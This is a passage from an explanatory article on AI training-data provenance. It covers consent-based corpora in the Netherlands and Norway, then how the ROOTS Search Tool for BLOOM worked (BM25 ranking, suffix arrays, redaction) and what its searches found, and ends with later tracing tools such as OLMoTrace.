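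BigScience could not have gained much from the same filter, because website owners did not begin blocking AI crawlers in large numbers until mid-2023, a year after BLOOM's release.

Projects in smaller languages have gone further and negotiated with publishers. The Dutch *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) is based on the principle that developers need written consent or a permissive licence. It excludes even Wikipedia, because Wikipedia's licence requires adaptations to carry the same terms and a court might consider a trained model an adaptation. For code, it accepts only a few permissive licences, which rules out the GPL files that dominate the code in ROOTS.

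The strict rules left them with 36 billion tokens of Dutch and about 490 billion of English, code, German and Danish, compared with the 15 trillion used for Apertus. Old books could not make up the difference, as Van Oort and colleagues note that *Common Corpus*, a much larger open collection, has only about 8 billion Dutch tokens, mostly from texts about 140 years old.

The GPT-NL model also learned from a second collection, which publishers licensed to the project and outsiders cannot download. TNO, the Dutch research organisation that leads the project, says on its page *GPT‑NL* that data providers have a say through a Content Board and receive part of the revenue. TNO controls who obtains the model so that it can notify users when someone withdraws data. These arrangements resemble parts of the framework that Jernite and her co-authors proposed. The project has €13.5 million of public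 money, whereas BigScience had no budget for licence fees.

Norway has combined paid licences with open release. In August 2026 the National Library launched language models in both written forms of Norwegian. Urke (2026) reports in *Norge betaler for språkmodeller trent på aviser* that the library used copyrighted newspaper text in both the initial training and the later tuning. The models are free to use, according to *Ny språkmodell trent på innhold fra norske aviser lansert* (2026), an announcement by Mediebedriftene, the Norwegian media companies' association. The licences cover the newspapers' copyright, but the people in the articles are not parties to them, and asking each person for consent would be about as difficult as it was for BigScience.

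## How the ROOTS Search Tool works and what it found

Most people whose writing went into ROOTS had no part in the decision to use it, and at first had no easy way to check whether it was included. The ROOTS Search Tool, Piktus's main documented contribution to the project, let anyone with a web browser search the corpus.

Piktus and her seven co-authors argue in their paper on the tool that developers should read training data as well as measure it. Researchers had begun to describe large datasets with statistics, but the team found few tools for easily reading the text itself. Without reading it, they argue, nobody can tell which varieties of language a model will handle well, whether its developers obtained the text ethically, or whether an answer is a memorised passage. They hoped to make this kind of reading "an essential step in the development of LLMs" (large language models).

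One of their examples is the abbreviation "LLM". Passages from ROOTS show that it means "large language model" in the academic papers, but mostly "limited liability company" or "Legum Magister", a law degree, in OSCAR. A count would show only how often it occurs.

The Decoder reported that Piktus announced the tool on Twitter by asking "Why do LMs say what they say?" and hoped that "now we might get a better idea". She added that people need to be able to browse training text without knowing how to program.

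The authors submitted the first version of their paper on 27 February 2023, but some version of the tool was running by 28 October 2022, about five months after the workshop ended. The October date comes from a Twitter post by William Held, cited in the paper, about a problem the tool had brought to light. Twitter encodes the time of posting in each post's identifying number.

In the February version of their paper, Piktus and colleagues called their work the first principled effort to provide search access to the training corpus of an existing large language model. By July, they claimed only to be the first to provide both fuzzy and exact search. The narrower claim is safer because a searchable index of C4 already existed.

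### Fuzzy search

Fuzzy search, the default, finds passages that share words with the query, in any order. Documents in ROOTS range from very short to 282,571 words, which makes them hard to compare, so the team cut them into snippets of at most 128 words.

They then built 13 indices: one for computer code, one each for the Indic and Niger-Congo language groups, and one for each of ten other languages. Like the index of a book, each lists the places where a word occurs. The tool ranks the matching snippets with BM25, a standard formula that favours snippets containing rare query words, repeated query words and little else. In one common form, a snippet's score is the sum, over all the words in the query, of

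IDF × f / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L/A))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the snippet, L is the snippet's length and A is the average length. The setting k₁ controls how quickly repetition stops adding to the score, and b controls how much length matters. IDF, or inverse document frequency, measures how rare the word is:

IDF = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

N is the number of snippets in the index and n is the number that contain the word.

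Suppose an index has 1,000 snippets, of which 100 contain "Lisbon" and five contain "acquittal". The IDF is 2.30 for "Lisbon" and 5.20 for "acquittal". With k₁ = 0.9 and b = 0.4, the defaults in the Pyserini software that the team used, a search for both words gives these scores to three snippets of average length:

| Snippet contains | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Lisbon" three times | 2.30 × 3/3.9 | 1.77 |
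| "acquittal" once | 5.20 × 1/1.9 | 2.74 |
| Both words once | (2.30 + 5.20) × 1/1.9 | 3.95 |

One mention of the rare word adds more to the score than three mentions of the common one. A snippet half as long that contained each word once would score 4.36.

Fuzzy search works better in some languages than in others. For English, the software reduces words to a common stem, so a search for "trial" also finds "trials". For the Indic and Niger-Congo languages, Vietnamese and Basque, the team only split the text at spaces, so the index treats every form of a word as a separate word. A Swahili search for *mtoto* (child) will not find *watoto* (children).

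The 13 indices cover about 598 million documents, divided into 2.17 billion snippets. The indices occupy 2.5 terabytes, compared with 1.6 terabytes for the text. Exact search needs another data structure.

### Exact search

A user who puts a query in double quotation marks gets only passages that contain exactly those characters. For this the team built a suffix array, which is a sorted list of every position in the corpus. A suffix is all the text from one position to the end. The word "papaya" has six suffixes, which in alphabetical order are:

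| Place in the list | Suffix | Starts at letter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 6 |
| 2 | apaya | 2 |
| 3 | aya | 4 |
| 4 | papaya | 1 |
| 5 | paya | 3 |
| 6 | ya | 5 |

To find "pa", a program compares it with an entry near the middle, such as "aya". Because "pa" comes after "aya" alphabetically, the program can skip the first three entries and repeat the process with the rest. Sorting puts all the suffixes that begin with "pa" next to each other, in places 4 and 5. The program can report two matches, at letters 1 and 3, without reading the whole word.

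Each comparison halves the part of the list left to search, so about 41 comparisons are enough to find a place among 1.6 trillion positions.

The team built one suffix array for all of ROOTS, so exact search covers all languages at once. It shows the total number of matches and lists them in random order. It is also sensitive to capitalization and punctuation, so a search for "Maria Lopes" will miss "MARIA LOPES" and "Lopes, Maria".

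### Openness and control

The search tool covered all of ROOTS, including the datasets that BigScience could not release, so it had to let people examine text they were not allowed to download.

Piktus and colleagues relied mainly on short snippets, which they say leave no practical way to reconstruct the corpus. Exact search shows the words on both sides of a match, so a patient user could probably piece together a single document by searching for the last few words of each snippet, but copying hundreds of millions of documents this way would not be feasible.

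The limit seems to have been looser for Chinese. The paper's totals work out to an average of about 2,300 bytes per Chinese snippet and 680 per English one. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so a program that counted words by spaces would have cut the text into much longer pieces.

Each result has an identifier made up of the dataset's name, the document's number and the position of the snippet or match. A researcher with access to the full corpus can use the identifier to find the original document. The tool also links to the source web page where it can, but ROOTS has web addresses only for the sites that BigScience selected from Common Crawl.

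BigScience had redacted personal information from OSCAR before training BLOOM, but the stored copy still contained it. The team therefore ran an improved version of the redaction program on every search result before displaying it. A search for "gmail.com" returned passages with coloured labels in place of the hidden details, so users could see that the corpus contained personal information without seeing most of it. The code of a related version on Hugging Face replaces these details with the word "REDACTED" and the type of information.

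The difference between the stored and redacted copies also limits what a search can prove about BLOOM, because an email address in the stored copy of OSCAR may never have been in the model's training data.

Piktus and colleagues acknowledge that the tool could display sensitive information and help malicious users gather material on a topic from many sources. As precautions, they redacted the results, showed only short snippets and required users to apply for access to full documents. These measures made bulk copying difficult and hid most contact details, but they offered little protection against someone searching for a particular person. The redaction program did not hide names, and it changed the results but not the index, so a stalker who already knew someone's email address could probably have searched for it and read the surrounding text.

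### What the searches found

Nearly every finding in the paper comes from one search or a few. A single search can show that something is in the corpus, but not how common it is or how much it influenced BLOOM.

Even one confirmed passage can matter a great deal to whether a test is fair. Held's post concerned XNLI, a 15-language test of whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. A model that saw test material during training may repeat remembered answers instead of working them out. Piktus and colleagues report that a user of the tool found that BLOOM should not be evaluated on XNLI for this reason. They do not say how much of XNLI was in ROOTS, or which part.

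The searches also turned up languages that BigScience had not meant to include. The team found Danish and Ukrainian in posts from Stack Exchange (a network of question-and-answer sites), in OSCAR and in academic papers. These were isolated examples, but *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (2022), the paper on BLOOMZ, reports a systematic check that ran a language-identification program on every sentence in a random sample of ROOTS. The program identified 0.54% of the sample as Japanese, 0.28% as Italian, 0.21% as German and 0.03% as Russian.

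The Russian share is about as large as the combined share of the 22 African languages that BigScience deliberately included, although the two are measured differently. These small percentages are uncertain because language-identification programs make mistakes, especially with short sentences, and some of the "Japanese" may be Chinese. The paper also gives the size of its 1% sample as 51 million documents, which does not fit the total of 598 million reported by Piktus and colleagues.

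Other searches showed what the filters had missed or damaged. At least five snippets from OSCAR contained false arguments that Barack Obama was born in Kenya. Processing had removed the opening paragraphs of one news article. The Decoder reports that the team also found racial slurs and sexually explicit language, some of it from film subtitles, which a model learns from without the film to show that a character is speaking.

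The team used two passages from Shakespeare to study memorisation in BLOOM. The model correctly continued Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech, both when it always chose the most probable next token and when it chose at random among the most likely ones. It failed to continue a less famous passage from *Macbeth*, which begins "I am in this earthly world". The tool found at least 47 sources for the *Hamlet* passage and at least seven for the one from *Macbeth*.

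This fits the known link between repetition and memorisation, but two passages are too few to establish how many copies memorisation takes, and these two also differ in other ways. Still, the comparison shows that BLOOM could be trained on a passage at least seven times and fail to reproduce it.

BLOOM ended the *Macbeth* passage with its own wording about doing good and doing harm, and an exact search confirmed that this ending was not in ROOTS. Piktus and colleagues suggest that phrases such as "do more harm than good" were its likely indirect sources. This is a reasonable guess, but searching the corpus cannot test it.

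They also looked at prejudice. Earlier research had found that GPT-3 completed "Two Muslims walked into" with violence 66% of the time. BLOOM mentioned guns or death in four out of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to show that BLOOM was less biased, since a model with a true rate of 66% would produce four or fewer violent answers about one time in twelve. When they searched ROOTS for "Two Muslims", many of the passages from OSCAR mentioned violence or terrorism, while those from Wikipedia, academic papers and the selected websites were more varied. This supports the project's decision to choose sources by hand where it could, although the team did not count the passages.

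Searches can also show what a model had no chance to learn. ROOTS has 231 references to the death of Queen Elizabeth, but they concern Elizabeth I, who died in 1603, not Elizabeth II, who died after BLOOM's release. The team also asked BLOOM when the Golden Gate Bridge had been moved across Egypt for the second time. BLOOM answered that the first time was in the late 19th century, when the bridge was moved from San Francisco to Cairo. The team found no mention in ROOTS of the bridge or anything else being moved between those cities, so BLOOM had apparently invented the story rather than copied it.

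### A person who finds their own data

Someone who searches for their name in quotation marks and finds a passage about their illness can see which dataset it came from, and perhaps follow a link to the original page. They can also use a button beside the result to flag it and explain that the passage violates their privacy. A writer who finds a copyrighted story can flag it the same way.

Nobody had a duty to act on the nurse's report. Piktus and colleagues explain that the project's governance structure operated only during the workshop. They collected the reports mainly for research on how communities might govern data together, and say a future project with the same hosts and agreements could use the reports to honour removal requests.

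BigScience had released BLOOM before the earliest evidence that the tool was online, so even a prompt removal would have come too late to keep the passage out of BLOOM's training. The nurse could ask the original website to take the page down, but the copy in ROOTS would remain. People could use the tool to find such a problem, but the removal procedure that Jernite and colleagues had proposed was not in place to deal with it.

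### The tool's closure and its successors

The tool no longer works. During a brief early outage, a user, alex-gptzero, reported in *Tool giving 500 errors* that every search failed and offered to host the tool. A BigScience member replied that the server should be back that day. Later, Hugging Face's *roots-search* page listed the tool as "Paused", and it now shows a "Runtime error". The last change to the code was made from Piktus's account about three years ago. The code is still public, but reviving the tool would require access to the full corpus and several terabytes of storage.

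Later tools have mostly started from a model's answer instead of a user's question. BigCode's Hugging Face search page for its StarCoder2 model helps programmers check whether generated code copies an existing project, so they can credit its author. It uses only the first 200 characters of a query.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ambitious system from the Allen Institute for AI, which works with the institute's OLMo models, whose training data is public. When a user asks a question, the system highlights parts of the model's reply that occur word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them. For one of these models, it searches 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) and takes about 4.5 seconds for an average reply.

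OLMoTrace combines the two methods used in the ROOTS tool. It first uses a suffix array to find the longest match that starts at each token of the reply, which takes one lookup per token, however long the match is. If the training data were the word "papaya" and the reply contained "pad", then "pad" would fall between "aya" and "papaya" in the sorted list of suffixes. The longest match must be with one of these neighbours, so the program compares "pad" with both and finds "pa".

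The program then discards most of the matches, keeping those made up of the rarest combinations of words. For a reply of 458 tokens, it keeps 23. It retrieves up to ten passages for each match and uses BM25 to rank the documents by their relevance to the conversation.

The ranking is imperfect. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, grade the results for 98 conversations, which rated 63% of the top documents relevant. They also warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the reply. For example, OLMo wrote "I'm going on an adventure" in a story in the style of Tolkien, and OLMoTrace found the same words in fan fiction about hobbits, but the model could have learned the phrase from many other places.

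Someone who doubts a model's answer would do better with OLMoTrace, which finds the relevant phrases so the reader doesn't have to guess them. The ROOTS tool would suit the nurse better because she could search for her name even if no model had ever mentioned it.

Word-for-word matching also fails when a model changes what it copies. If a program contains the line "total = price * count" and a model writes "sum = cost * n", the two lines do the same thing but share only the symbols. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a preliminary test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method, HST, on fragments of seven tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. On fragments longer than 15 tokens, it scored 29.7 to 45.3 points lower than HST on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranked in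 the results. The new names had broken the code into short pieces that many unrelated programs also contained.
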